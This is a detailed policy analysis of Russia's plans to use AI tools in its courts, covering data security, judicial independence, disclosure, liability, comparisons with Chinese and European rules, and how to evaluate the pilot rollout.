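Data kept in Russia can still leave the courts, because the hosting provider may be a private company. The Law on Personal Data lets an organisation hand processing to a contractor. The contractor must keep the data confidential, but it answers to the organisation, not to the people whose data it handles. Its engineers may need access when something breaks. They may also want to keep transcripts that secretaries have corrected, to improve a speech recogniser. Kunev's ban on public clouds, as РАПСИ reported it, does not settle whether a supplier may keep transcripts for this purpose.

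The planned Digital Justice system will also need many external connections. On 13 November 2026 Krasnov signed Supreme Court order No. 73-П, a separate plan for the digital transformation of the courts up to 2030. The plan centres on a "digital court file" and has courts exchange data electronically with the parties, state bodies and other state information systems. Each connection can save someone from fetching a certificate in person, but it also gives attackers another way into the system.

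A cyberattack on the courts' previous system shows that this risk is real. Digital Justice is to replace Правосудие ("Justice"), a failed system that cost billions of roubles, according to CNews. In October 2024 the attack put that system and many court websites out of action for weeks. The news site Mediazona later reported, citing state auditors, that about 89 million files had been lost. The attack did not involve AI, but it hit the courts' own infrastructure, where the AI tools are supposed to be safe.

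Lawyers raised the issue as soon as the Concept became public. Business FM reported that the legal experts it consulted in September 2026 approved of AI as an assistant but had a reservation about personal data. A year earlier, Anton Chudesenko of the Russian Academy of Sciences had warned in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology in the Judicial Process* (Chudesenko, 2025) that someone could hack or manipulate an AI system and so cause wrong rulings. He wanted courts to begin with an experimental regime, limited to the work of court staff, while lawmakers prepared risk-based rules.

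The Supreme Court could answer much of the criticism, without helping attackers, by publishing a few contract terms: who owns the servers, which outsiders can open a file, how long the system keeps transcripts, and whether suppliers may train models on them.

### What the AI law leaves out

Russia now has a general AI law, but it barely affects the courts. Most of Law No. 243-FZ took effect on 1 September 2026, two days before Krasnov approved the Concept, and the rest takes effect in March 2027. According to AI Atlas, the law mainly supports Russian developers of models with at least one billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). It has no rules for AI in criminal proceedings. As of July 2026, Russian judges had no national guidelines on using AI either.

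Under the law, a "sovereign" model is one that Russian companies develop at every stage, while a "national" model may contain foreign components. The government will decide which settings to restrict to these two kinds of model. If the courts are among them, a tool built on a foreign model could still qualify as national.

Both kinds must comply with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". This could cause a problem in a custody dispute, for example, where the judge needs a fair summary of each parent's arguments. A model trained to avoid certain subjects may omit or soften an argument that the judge is legally required to address. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

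The law also requires that users be able to identify AI-generated sound and images, though it does not make labels compulsory. Court rulings are text, so this provision doesn't cover them. A party who wants to know whether AI helped write a ruling has to rely on the procedural codes, which parliament wrote without AI in mind.

### Equal rulings and whose rule they follow

Two borrowers with identical contracts should get the same ruling in Vologda and Irkutsk, but the ruling may depend on whether an overworked judge has seen the latest resolution of the Supreme Court's Plenum. A good search tool would show every district judge that resolution within seconds. This would help people without lawyers most, because they are the least able to find it themselves. It could also protect judges from local pressure, since it is easier to refuse an official's request when they can cite a clear Supreme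 Court position.

Some Russian scholars accept this aim with conditions. *The Judiciary in the Context of the Digital Transformation* (2026) discusses AI as a means to uniform practice under strict human control, but considers it unacceptable to give AI powers that can change a person's life. Chudesenko argues that because software needs facts in a standard form, it can miss what is unusual about a case and steer the court towards a more general and less fair result.

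The texts the developers use also matter, as pre-trial detention shows. Krasnov told the February meeting that courts still grant an extremely high share of investigators' requests for detention. He added that the Supreme Court's legal positions already direct judges towards house arrest where the alleged crime is less serious. According to the text of his report, courts rubber-stamp decisions especially when investigators ask for an extension on grounds unchanged for a year.

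A tool that compares a draft detention extension with the Supreme Court's positions would flag it, while one that learns from lower courts' usual practice would write another extension. Kunev's plan includes both official positions and practice in similar cases. For detention at least, following the Supreme Court more closely would give defendants more protection than they have now. Krasnov excluded terrorism and espionage cases, where he said there is no alternative to custody.

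Learning from judicial practice poses the same problem in criminal cases. Russian courts acquit well under 1% of defendants, according to official statistics. If one case in 300 ended in an acquittal and a tool showed the judge 50 similar cases, the list would contain no acquittals about 85% of the time. The judge could easily conclude that courts never acquit in such cases.

Many defendants plead guilty and courts close other cases without a conviction, so the low acquittal rate doesn't by itself prove that the courts are unfair. Still, Russian juries acquit far more often than judges do, although juries hear only a small and unusual share of cases.

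### Central control

The main objection to uniformity concerns the independence of the court that sets the standard. UN experts have criticised Russian judges' lack of independence for years. Gabriela Knaul, then the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, visited Russia in 2013 and warned about the power of court chairmen over the judges below them. Mariana Katzarova, who has monitored human rights in Russia for the UN since 2023, has criticised the courts' role in punishing opponents of the government and of the war in Ukraine. If the law itself punishes peaceful speech, a tool that makes judges apply it more evenly does not make the results more just.

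Other research suggests that this does not describe most cases. In *Everyday Law in Russia* (2017), the American scholar Kathryn Hendley found that Russians use the courts for ordinary disputes, and that judges mostly decide them according to the law. Greater consistency would be a clear gain in disputes over unpaid wages and utility bills, which matter to far more people than political trials do.

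Judges also have personal reasons to follow the higher courts. Researchers at the Institute for the Rule of Law in St Petersburg have described how a judge's career suffers when higher courts overturn the judge's rulings. A judge who is warned that a draft departs from a legal position therefore has reason to fear that signing it could hurt their record. Krasnov says judges must be able to disagree with AI, and many will do so over a wrong date, but disagreeing with the Supreme Court's own position takes more courage.

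Such disagreement can be useful. A judge may depart from a position because the facts differ or because the position has produced unforeseen and unfair results. If no judge does so, the Supreme Court loses an early sign that it should reconsider. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) similarly warns in its AI charter that over-reliance on the technology could make case law stagnate.

Kunev's planned log would make departures much more visible. Higher courts now learn of them mainly through appeals. Suppose a justice of the peace with 490 cases a month dismisses the tool's warning in about ten of them (2%), and the parties appeal one. The log would record all ten departures, but the higher court would learn of only one through the appeal.

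The Supreme Court has declared an interest in this kind of information. In February Krasnov instructed his staff to track consistently how lower courts carry out the Plenum's resolutions, and he expects Supreme Court judges to monitor lower courts' decisions more actively. He also called for judges to be independent and able to resist outside pressure. He probably thinks these aims go together, because a judge who follows published positions is harder to bribe or bully. But pressure from above can be just as strong, and the court system itself would hold the log.

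Supporters see the same log as a safeguard, and the disagreement is about who may open it and for what purpose. Elena Galyashina, a professor at Kutafin Moscow State Law University, told Вести in September 2026 that the Concept is "very progressive" because it keeps the judge in the key role, makes the procedures understandable and records every interaction with the system. She said it takes account of the fears of both citizens and judges.

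In criminal cases, judges must keep their deliberations secret, and an appeal court has to overturn a verdict if they don't. If a judge asks the tool "is this enough for theft?" while writing the verdict, the log contains part of the deliberation. The system could keep those entries sealed unless a court orders their release in a particular case, and give the Supreme Court's staff only totals for large groups of judges. The totals would still show which legal positions judges often reject, which the Supreme Court needs to know to improve those positions.

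Kunev has said that the system will log every interaction, and Krasnov has said that the models use the Supreme Court's positions. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the log to discipline a judge, or that judges in the trial depart from those positions less often than before. The fear that these things will happen is a reasonable inference from how Russian courts already treat judges. The courts could test it by comparing how often judges depart from the same positions in trial regions and elsewhere, before and after the tools arrive.

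### Whether the parties find out

Since May 2026, a resolution of the Supreme Court's Plenum on preparing cases for trial has required parties in Russian civil cases to tell the court when they submit evidence obtained with AI. AI Atlas lists no matching duty for judges to tell the parties about their own use of AI.

There are respectable reasons for the difference. A court doesn't announce which legal database it searched or which assistant prepared the first draft. The reasoning in a ruling has to justify the outcome, however the judge produced it. If half of all documents carried a notice that AI had helped, people would soon stop reading it, and some losing parties would appeal merely because of the notice.

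A woman who had partly won a claim against Russian Post missed the deadline for a further appeal. She argued, among other things, that a typing error in the appeal ruling suggested that AI had written it. AI Atlas reports that the Second Cassation Court replied in April 2026 that such an error was no reason to restore the deadline. The woman had attended the hearing and received the ruling in good time.

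The argument for silence is weaker when the tool gives the judge something the parties cannot see. Both sides can look up a statute or a published ruling, but an AI-generated summary of the file, or a sheet showing the usual sentence in similar cases, may exist only on the judge's screen. The Constitution guarantees adversarial proceedings with equal rights for the parties, and a party can't answer material it doesn't know about.

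The tool's output itself would therefore be the most useful thing to disclose. If the defence saw, for example, that the tool had compared the defendant with 20 others, it could point out that 17 of them had earlier convictions. Judges would lose little time, because the parties would do part of the checking.

Equality also depends on the tools each side has. In September 2025, the Prosecutor General's Office approved its own digital strategy, which includes plans for AI to draft prosecutors' documents and find relevant case law. Defence lawyers can use ISKRA from Garant or a similar assistant from its competitor ConsultantPlus, but they must protect their clients' secrets. Sergei Zubkov, vice-president of the Federal Chamber of Advocates, has warned that confidential information may leak to foreign servers. A prosecutor with an official tool inside a secure network does not have to weigh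 that risk when deciding whether to use AI.

### Challenging a ruling

An appeal claiming that AI wrote the judgment currently has little chance of success. In March 2026 the Fourth Cassation Court heard the case of two police officers convicted of bribery. Their lawyers claimed that AI had generated parts of the judgment, and submitted a report by a linguist who found signs of mechanically inserted text. The court saw no evidence of "robotised justice". It added that Russian law allows courts to use technical tools in drafting as long as they make the decision themselves, according to AI Atlas.

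That is a sensible reading of the Criminal Procedure Code, which lets courts produce a judgment by technical means if the judges sign it. But it leaves the parties with the difficult task of proving both that the judge used AI and that the judge did not really decide. The best evidence would be the log. Unless the courts let the parties see it, a lawyer can rely only on the style of the text, which is weak evidence because clumsy repetition was common in Russian judgments long before language models.

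On appeal, it is usually better to challenge an error in the ruling than the use of AI. If the ruling awards the wrong sum or cites a case that does not exist, the appeal court can correct it without knowing what caused the error. This doesn't work when AI influences the ruling without leaving a visible error, for example when a judge sets a higher fine because the AI draft suggested a high number.

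Parties may also find it harder to get a full review. In February Krasnov proposed that regional courts should review final rulings by justices of the peace only selectively, after deciding whether a complaint is admissible. He expects this to shorten proceedings and let people attend closer to home, and the higher courts are overloaded. But justices of the peace issue large numbers of the simple documents that AI is best suited to draft. A repeated mistake in those documents may be small in each case, so a filter for serious violations could reject each complaint about it.

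Litigants have few options left for appeal outside Russia. The European Court of Human Rights can't examine events in Russia after 16 September 2022, when the country stopped being bound by the European Convention. According to the February report, the Supreme Court has since deleted guidance based on the Convention. Russia is still bound by the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, whose Article 14 protects the right to a fair trial. The UN Human Rights Committee can consider individual complaints under the Covenant, but it can't overturn a judgment.

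More guidance is coming from the Supreme Court, which announced a nationwide review of AI cases on 27 May 2026. The review will cover liability and damages, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Supreme Court to Launch First Comprehensive Review of AI Legal Cases* (2026). AI Atlas adds that it includes challenges to rulings that judges allegedly made with AI. In June, Парламентская газета still described the case law as fragmentary. Clear rules would help, but the court that writes them is also introducing the AI tools.

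### Who answers for a mistake

Kunev said that the judge assesses the facts, applies the law and bears full responsibility for the text of the ruling, and that this principle allows no broader interpretation, РАПСИ reported. Judges therefore can't blame the software for errors in a ruling. The same applies to parties who submit invented citations.

Responsibility in this sense does less for the person harmed than it suggests. A higher court can overturn the ruling, and a serious breach can lead to disciplinary action against the judge, but compensation is limited. Under Article 1070 of the Civil Code, the state pays for a wrongful conviction or detention whether or not anyone was at fault. For most other harm caused by a court's decision, it pays only if a criminal verdict has established the judge's guilt.

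Suppose a judge signs a draft payment order for 80,000 roubles when the documents show a debt of 30,000. The bank takes the money, and the debtor borrows at high interest to pay the rent. The debtor can have the order cancelled and get the extra 50,000 roubles back, but the state will not normally pay the interest on the loan because the judge has committed no crime. The debtor also has no contract with the software company under which to claim that interest.

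The court's existing contract could require the company to pay a penalty if its error rate in independent checks exceeded an agreed limit. The state could also set up a simple compensation fund for errors caused by a court's own software. Neither would require proof that a judge had committed a crime. Without such measures, the courts and the supplier share the savings from AI, while the person named in the document bears most of the harm from an error.

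### Services for people who go to court

The public may notice AI first when filing a claim. Российская газета reports that the planned services are meant to check papers and help people write their applications. Supporters have a strong case for this. Galyashina said that everyone who goes to court knows how much time the registry takes, and Некрасова, writing for ГАРАНТ, considers the Concept long overdue given the courts' workload. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, a clear draft with the right attachments may decide whether a judge hears the case.

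*On Artificial Intelligence Application in Court Practice* (2026) discusses formal checks, which are the safest part of the trial but still need a rule for mistakes. If the service approves an application but the court returns it, the limitation period may run out before the person can file again. The simplest remedy would be to keep the original filing date whenever the court's own service had found the papers complete.

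If the service drafts claims, that raises a question of impartiality, because the court would be helping one side before the other has heard of the case. Unlike a lender's lawyers, a debtor might need such help, so the service should also draft objections and replies, starting with the objection to a payment order, which needs no reasons and can be very short.

Forecasting case outcomes is the riskiest service. A person who reads "30% chance of success" may give up, although the claim could still be worth filing. On a claim for 200,000 roubles, a 30% chance is worth 60,000 roubles on average, while the court fee is 7,000. The percentage alone is a poor guide because the decision also depends on the amount claimed, the court fee, other costs and the effort involved. The forecast may also be wrong for that person, since it is based on past cases, which leave out people who settled or gave up.

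The courts also have an interest in the result, because they are short of judges and every discouraged claim saves them work. A tool that is slightly too pessimistic would look like a success in the caseload figures, though nobody has suggested that the courts would distort the forecasts on purpose. It would be safer to show the conditions for winning and the documents that usually prove them instead of the percentage.

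People will also type sensitive facts into these services before they have decided to sue. A woman might describe domestic violence and then not file, or an employee might name an employer. The system should delete unfiled drafts after a short time, without showing them to the judge or sharing them with other state bodies.

Krasnov wants a law requiring people and companies to receive court mail through their accounts on the state services portal. He argued in the February report that this would save postage and stop parties from deliberately avoiding hearings. But some people will not use the portal at all, and an elderly debtor who never logs in could miss the deadline for objecting to a payment order. Sending paper letters in such cases would cost the court little and reach the people least likely to catch a software error otherwise.

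## Limits set in China and Europe

In 2022, China's top court adopted a rule, much like Krasnov's, that AI may assist judges but not decide cases. European guidelines from December 2025 contain the same principle. The surrounding rules differ, for example on whether a judge can switch the tool off and whether the parties learn that the judge used it.

### What Krasnov agreed in Beijing

On 21 October 2026 Krasnov and Zhang Jun, president of China's Supreme People's Court, signed a cooperation agreement. It covers exchanges of experience, digital technology in the courts and staff training, РАПСИ reported. Krasnov also proposed a joint programme for 2027–2028 that would include work on AI in court proceedings. The magazine Профиль wrote that the two courts had agreed to introduce AI jointly, which goes further than the Russian court's account. The day after the signing, Krasnov suggested a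 similar exchange of experience to China's justice minister, He Rong, according to Ведомости.

Krasnov also toured the Chinese court's "smart court" laboratory. There, according to Sputnik's Chinese service, he learned how China uses digital tools to speed up cases, reduce judges' workload, fight corruption and make rulings more uniform. He told Zhang that the aims of the Russian Concept largely match China's.

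According to РАПСИ, he singled out a set of Chinese rules published on 7 September, praising them as a signal that the uncontrolled development of generative AI was over. But those rules concern lawsuits about AI, and Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* describes them as guidance on who is liable when AI causes harm, for example through a deepfake. The main rules on how Chinese judges use AI are four years old.

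### The Chinese rule and the tools behind it

*Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, issued by China's Supreme People's Court in 2022, forbids AI to decide in a judge's place, however advanced the technology becomes. AI output is for reference only, and whoever decides the case remains responsible. Users may also refuse the tool or stop using it at any time. This right goes further than Krasnov's promise to Коммерсантъ that a judge must be able to disagree with AI, because a judge can disagree with a suggestion only after seeing it.

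Zhang repeated the principle in his report to the national legislature in March 2026. He said that AI must keep an assistive role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

The 2022 document limits who may decide cases but sets few limits on what else AI may do. It encourages courts to use AI to review evidence, draft documents, generate hearing records, suggest similar cases and predict the outcome of lawsuits. It would allow nearly everything in the Russian Concept.

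China's courts are further along than Russia's in using language models. The University of Oxford's *China* (2025), a companion to the AI Atlas pages on Russia, describes a national platform built on 320 million court rulings, cases and other legal texts. Shenzhen's courts built their own system on the Supreme People's Court's model in 2024. That year, a district court in Zhuhai also began using a model it had developed and trained itself. In Russia, five regions are testing five domestic language models, РАПСИ reported in October, while 21 regions are testing speech recognition. Krasnov said that dictionaries loaded into the models help them analyse court data "without errors", but the models could still invent rulings even if the dictionaries prevent misspellings.

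Chinese courts have also relied heavily on private companies. According to the University of Oxford, more than 400 court, prosecution and police officials advised about 300 staff of the company iFlyTek on Shanghai's 206 System, which checks evidence and recommends sentences in criminal cases. The law professor Zheng Xi (2025), in *科技企业参与人工智能司法应用及其规制*, argues that such companies take part in judging as well as supplying the software. An engineer who decides which facts the software extracts from an indictment affects what the judge sees first. The same would be true in Russia, where the makers of the models are still unnamed.

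China already has a guide to using AI agents in courts, while Russia's Supreme Court is only studying them. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court and three research institutions published *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (2026) in May. It recommends agents for repetitive work such as sending out documents and entering data, and warns that they could weaken judges' core powers.

### Time saved in Chinese courts

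Official Chinese figures show large time savings. China Daily (2025) reported that the time needed to prepare a document in Shenzhen fell from an hour to under five minutes. According to the University of Oxford, the High People's Court of Hainan, a southern island province, reports that courts there reach judgments in half the time, write them in 70% less time and prepare other procedural documents up to 90% faster.

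These figures measure time, not accuracy, and come from the courts or state media. Neither set includes a comparison with similar courts without AI, so other reforms may explain part of the change.

The savings would also be smaller for much of the work in Russia. Shenzhen judges averaged 744 cases each in 2025, or about three per working day. A Russian justice of the peace has about 23 a day and may spend only five minutes on a payment order, so AI could not save an hour of drafting on each one. The Chinese results are more relevant to Russian district and commercial courts, where judges write long reasoned judgments.

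### Similar-case alerts and pressure to conform

Chinese judges can receive lists of similar rulings, which they can read or ignore, and warnings that their own decisions are unusual. The High People's Court of Jiangsu, a province north of Shanghai, uses a platform that predicts a sentence from the case file and issues a warning if the actual sentence differs by more than a fixed threshold.

Suppose the platform predicts 20 months in prison and warns the judge when the sentence differs from that by more than 30%. The judge can impose anything from 14 to 26 months without a warning. A judge who thinks 12 months is right has to accept the warning or add two months. If many judges add the two months, later predictions based on their sentences will make 12 months look even more unusual.

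The warning may reveal that the judge overlooked an earlier conviction or that someone paid for a light sentence. Judges in China may also disregard the software's recommendations.

Critics doubt that judges feel free to do so. In *Automating Fairness?* (2021), the American scholar Rachel Stern and colleagues wrote that Chinese courts use automated analysis to monitor judges as well as to standardise their decisions. They warned that the data are incomplete, that the algorithms are often untested and that judges could lose authority. The 2022 rules support part of this criticism. They list similar-case suggestions under help with handling cases, but deviation warnings under court management, alongside corruption prevention. This suggests that a judge's superiors are meant to see the warnings too.

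Russia's planned check of draft rulings against legal positions would resemble the list of similar cases if only the judge saw the result, or the Jiangsu platform if each departure from those positions recorded in Kunev's log went to a higher court.

### The European guidelines

In December 2025, the commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, adopted its guidelines on generative AI. They are recommendations and don't apply to Russia, which left the Council in March 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

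CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) protect judges more than the Chinese rules do. Judges may opt out of AI suggestions, and they don't have to justify departing from one. A warning like Jiangsu's would therefore be acceptable only if no one could require a judge who ignored it to explain why.

The parties have a right to know which elements of a ruling were produced with the help of AI. Russian courts have no duty to disclose this. The state should also pay for harm caused by errors in a court's AI systems, whereas Russian law allows compensation for most judicial errors only if a judge has been convicted of a crime.

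The guidelines' rules on data are similar to Kunev's plan for a closed network but more detailed. Under the guidelines, contracts should bar suppliers from training models on court data without express permission and require them to delete the data after a set period. Courts should also be able to change suppliers without losing functions.

CEPEJ wants courts to ask first whether ordinary software would solve the problem, and then to introduce AI in stages:

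| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Staff training, safety protocols, an oversight committee |
| First phase | Transcription after the hearing, extraction of names and dates, simple procedural guidance for the public |
| Second phase | Automatic hearing minutes, standard documents, indexes of large files |
| Third phase | Case-law research, summaries of procedural documents, drafts that incorporate case law |

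The third phase requires a positive evaluation of the earlier ones and a plan for switching the tools off. Russia is testing transcription and case-law search at the same time, and it set its rollout date without waiting for the second group's results. However, CEPEJ suggests payment orders and small claims with only documentary evidence as pilot areas, which supports Momotov's view that such cases suit AI. The guidelines still require a judge to approve every output.

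The guidelines limit generative AI to technical support where a person's liberty is at stake. A screen that shows a Russian judge the usual sentence for similar crimes would be hard to reconcile with that limit. Another passage is less strict. It requires explanations and full human review for AI recommendations that affect liberty, which implies that courts may receive such recommendations.

Some of the requirements are difficult to meet. The guidelines say courts should use only interpretable models that show how they reach a result. Taken literally, this would exclude every current large language model, because nobody can fully trace how one arrives at an answer. The guidelines also say that procedural law should determine in advance when the system is used, without the judge having to activate it, which is hard to reconcile with a right to opt out.

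European courts are still cautious. In October 2025, 33 member states answered a CEPEJ survey, and 46% of them, or about 15, reported generative AI in their courts. According to the Ukrainian translation of the guidelines, 47% use it to summarise documents, 40% for transcription and hearing minutes, and 7% to help write judgments. These percentages appear to refer to the 15 or so states that use it, in which case the 7% is a single state. No state reported using it to estimate the outcome of a case, a service that Russia plans to offer the public.

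### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding in all 27 member states, treats an AI system as high-risk if a court uses it to help research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a specific case. The Act allows such systems, but their providers must manage risks, keep technical records and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. They must also design the system so that a person can oversee it effectively and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. If Russia had the same law, a supplier could not sell a court a case-analysis tool without giving an accuracy figure.

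People affected by a decision based on such a system can also ask for an explanation of AI's role in it. Unlike its nearest Russian equivalent, this right applies even when a human makes the decision.

Purely ancillary administrative work is outside the high-risk class if it does not affect the administration of justice in individual cases. The Act's preamble mentions communication between staff and the removal of names from rulings. The Act also has other exemptions from the high-risk class for systems that pose no significant risk, and two of them are relevant to the tasks being tested in Russia.

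The exemption for preparatory tasks can cover indexing, searching and processing text or speech. A supplier could argue that a summary of a case file only prepares the judge to read the file, but this argument is weak if the judge reads the summary instead.

Another exemption covers tools that detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, provided they don't replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. The preamble gives the example of checking afterwards whether a teacher departed from their usual grading. A tool that looks for regional differences in old rulings would probably qualify. One that checks a draft ruling before the judge signs it is less likely to, because its purpose is to make the judge reconsider. None of the exemptions applies to systems that profile people, which could include a tool that uses a defendant's personal history to suggest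 a sentence.

These duties were due to apply to court systems from August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). For now, courts in the EU can use the same kinds of tools as Russian courts without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, but they must still follow data protection law and national rules of procedure.

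### How each set of rules would treat the Russian tasks

The table applies the three sets of rules to the Russian tasks as officials have described them. The AI Act classifications are the least certain, because they depend on what the provider intends the system to do, and Russia has not published the specifications.

| Task | China's 2022 rules | CEPEJ guidelines | EU AI Act | What is arguable |
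|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Encouraged, including automatic records | First phase; automatic minutes in the second | Probably ancillary or preparatory | A model that condenses testimony selects what an appeal court will read |
| Summary of a case file | Not named, but close to the encouraged extraction of case information | Third phase, with verification by the judge | Probably high-risk | The supplier could call it preparatory |
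| Contradiction search | Fits the encouraged review of evidence | Second phase for simple consistency checks, third for deeper analysis | Probably high-risk | Comparing dates is a narrow task; choosing which conflicts matter is close to weighing evidence |
| Checking drafts against legal positions | Encouraged, with deviation warnings | Third phase; the judge need not explain a departure | Probably high-risk | A check made after the judge has finished might be exempt |
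| Drafting | Encouraged | Second phase for standard documents, third for drafts based on case law | Summons ancillary; reasons of a judgment high-risk | A payment order is a simple form, but it applies the law to a particular debt |
| Advice to citizens | Encouraged, including outcome predictions | First phase for simple guidance, with a warning about the risks | Probably not high-risk, since it does not assist a judge | This changes if the court uses the same tool to accept or reject applications |

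## How to tell whether the trial works

CEPEJ's guidelines would let a court move on to riskier AI tools only after a good evaluation of the simpler ones. Russia's Supreme Court is also to evaluate the first results, using "special metrics", before it extends the services to more courts, CNews reports. The Concept's targets for 2030 are the most likely basis for those metrics, and most of the targets don't measure the quality of justice.

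### The targets for 2030

Парламентская газета gives the fullest list. The table covers the four targets that officials and the press mention most.

| Target | What it measures | Baseline it needs | How courts could meet it without better justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 95% of judges use AI services regularly | Use | Share of judges who use each service now, and a definition of "regularly" | Put the court calendar and the AI tools behind one login, and count every login |
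| AI generates 30–50% of draft procedural documents | Use | Number of documents of each type, and how many of them ordinary templates already fill in | Relabel the templates as AI |
| Simple cases take 20–30% less time | Speed | Time from filing to ruling for the same types of case before the tools arrived | Rush the hearings, or stop counting slow cases as simple |
| 15–20% fewer complaints and overturned or changed rulings | How often people complain and higher courts step in | Complaints and reversals per 1,000 rulings, by type of case | Make it harder or more expensive to appeal |

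The trial could meet its first two targets even if the tools helped nobody. A judge who opens the search tool every morning and finds nothing useful still counts as a regular user. A summons with the date filled in counts as one document, the same as the reasons for a contested judgment. Moscow's justices of the peace have had a document builder since 2021, so the city might reach 30% by starting to count that tool as AI.

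Speed matters to the parties, but most of the time a case takes can be waiting. Suppose a simple claim takes 40 days, and the judge works on it for two hours. A tool that halves the judge's work saves an hour, but claims will still take 40 days unless the judge uses that hour to reach the next case sooner. Electronic summonses could save a week of postal delays without any AI. Progress toward the Concept's target would not show whether AI or electronic summonses had saved the time.

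The target for complaints and reversals comes closest to measuring quality, but both Парламентская газета and Ананьева describe it as a fall in the number of complaints and reversals, not in their share of all rulings. If the courts hear fewer cases, the number can fall even if judges make mistakes just as often.

The Concept has three more targets. One is to prepare more than 90% of hearing records with AI, which again measures use. Another is to raise the accuracy of analysing evidence and finding contradictions above 90%. How demanding this is depends on how the court defines accuracy. If a tool compares 100 pairs of passages and five of them conflict, a tool that never reports a conflict is right about 95 pairs, so it would meet the target without finding any of the conflicts. To show whether the tool is useful, the court would have to publish the share of real conflicts that it finds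 and the share of its warnings that are correct.

The most worrying target is the last one, that judges approve at least 80% of AI drafts without substantial edits. Together with the target for drafts, this means that 24–40% of all procedural documents would go out more or less as the AI wrote them, if judges use every draft. That would be fine for summonses, but for payment orders it would be good only if the drafts were correct. The approval rate doesn't show whether they are, because a judge could reach 100% by signing every draft unread.

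The target could also put pressure on judges. According to Life.ru, the Concept's section on risks lists resistance from the judicial community alongside invented rulings, data leaks and a possible loss of judges' independence. A court chairman who sees an approval rate of 60% could blame bad drafts or resistant judges, and a chairman who wants to meet the target has a reason to blame the judges.

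### Changes that have nothing to do with AI

A simple comparison of the same courts in 2025 and 2027 would be misleading, because too much else is changing. Civil cases fell by almost 23% in 2025 and administrative cases by 33%, before the trial began. A judge with 23% fewer cases of the same kind has about 30% more time for each one. If rulings improve after that, the extra time may be the reason.

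The fall will probably continue. Out-of-court collection of tax debts, one of its causes, affected only the last two months of 2025 but will affect all of 2026, the same year the first regions received the AI tools.

Losing these cases distorts the figures for reversals too. In an invented example, a group of courts issues 10,000 rulings a year. Of these, 6,000 are simple, and higher courts overturn 1% of them (60). The other 4,000 are contested, and higher courts overturn 11% (440). That makes 500 reversals, or 5% of all rulings. The next year, 2,300 of the simple cases no longer go to court, and nothing else changes. There are now 477 reversals among 7,700 rulings. The number of reversals has fallen by almost 5%, but the rate has risen to 6.2%. Someone could cite the fall in number as evidence that justice had improved, or the rise in the rate as evidence that it had got worse, even though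 every judge worked exactly as before.

Krasnov's February report mentions several other changes, some of them already in force and others only planned. They push the figures in different directions:

| Change | Likely effect on the figures, without any AI |
|---|---|
| New rules for reviewing civil and administrative rulings, in force since 2026 | More or fewer reversals, depending on the type of case |
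| Regional courts review final rulings by justices of the peace only selectively | Fewer reversals |
| Supreme Court judges follow lower courts' rulings more actively and correct errors quickly | More reversals |
| More people are exempt from court fees, including when they appeal because of a court's error | More complaints |
| One judge decides more types of case alone | Shorter cases |
| Courts fill some of the 3,500 vacant posts | Shorter cases, and more time for each |
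| Assistants take over some procedural work, and secretaries need fewer qualifications | Shorter cases, but perhaps worse hearing records |

The baseline year also matters, because in September 2024 Russia raised the fee for an individual's appeal in a civil case from 150 to 3,000 roubles. A comparison that starts before that date would probably show a drop in appeals unrelated to the quality of rulings.

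Krasnov put the baseline reversal rate at no more than 5%, but he did not give the exact rate or say whether it covers all rulings or only those that were appealed. For example, if parties appealed one ruling in ten and higher courts overturned 20% of those, the reversal rate would be 20% of appealed rulings but 2% of all rulings.

### The staged start as a test

The regions are getting the tools at different times, so for a while some courts have them and others don't. Comparing these two groups is better than comparing one year with another, because both work under the same laws and fees.

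| Period | Regions with speech recognition | Regions still without it |
|---|---|---|
| May to September 2026 | The first ten | The next eleven and the other 68 |
| From autumn 2026 until the national rollout | The first 21 | The other 68 |
| After the rollout | All | None |

An evaluator would measure the change in each group and subtract one from the other. Statisticians call this difference-in-differences. Suppose simple cases became much shorter in the regions with a tool:

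| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with the tool | 40 days | 30 days | 10 days shorter |
| Regions without it | 42 days | 35 days | 7 days shorter |

The regions with the tool cut the time by 10 days, or 25%, which meets the Concept's target. But the other regions also became seven days faster, presumably for reasons that applied everywhere, so only the remaining three days, or about 7.5% of the original 40, can be credited to the tool.

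The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. That is doubtful here, because the Supreme Court did not choose the regions by lottery. If it picked regions with energetic court chairmen and good equipment, their courts might have sped up faster than others anyway. An evaluator can partly test the assumption by checking whether case times in the first ten regions were already falling faster than elsewhere in 2023 and 2024. If they were, the assumption is wrong.

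The eleven second-stage regions are probably the best comparison for the first ten during the summer of 2026. The organisers selected them for the trial too, so they are likely to resemble the first ten more than the remaining 68 do. Of those 68, Bashkortostan, Tatarstan and Vladimir should be left out because they were already using AI in 2025, outside the trial. Including them would make the tools look less useful than they are. The city of Moscow is an equally poor comparison, because Российская газета traces its automation of the lowest courts to 2019.

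This comparison is also limited because only speech recognition runs in 21 regions, while the language models were running in five in October. Speech recognition can change how soon a hearing record is ready, how long the secretary works on it and how often the parties object to it. It can't speed up payment orders, which involve no hearing, and it is unlikely to have much effect on reversals. An evaluator who looked for a 20% fall in reversals after the first stage would probably not find one, and might wrongly conclude that the software had failed.

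Choosing by lottery which courts get the language models first would test the models much better than comparing regions. The Supreme Court can't connect every court on the same day, so some have to wait anyway, and drawing lots for the order would cost almost nothing. The experiment with 1,559 judges in Pakistan shows that a court system can assign an AI tool at random while still hearing cases. In Russia, half the district courts in a region, chosen by lot, could start three months before the other half.

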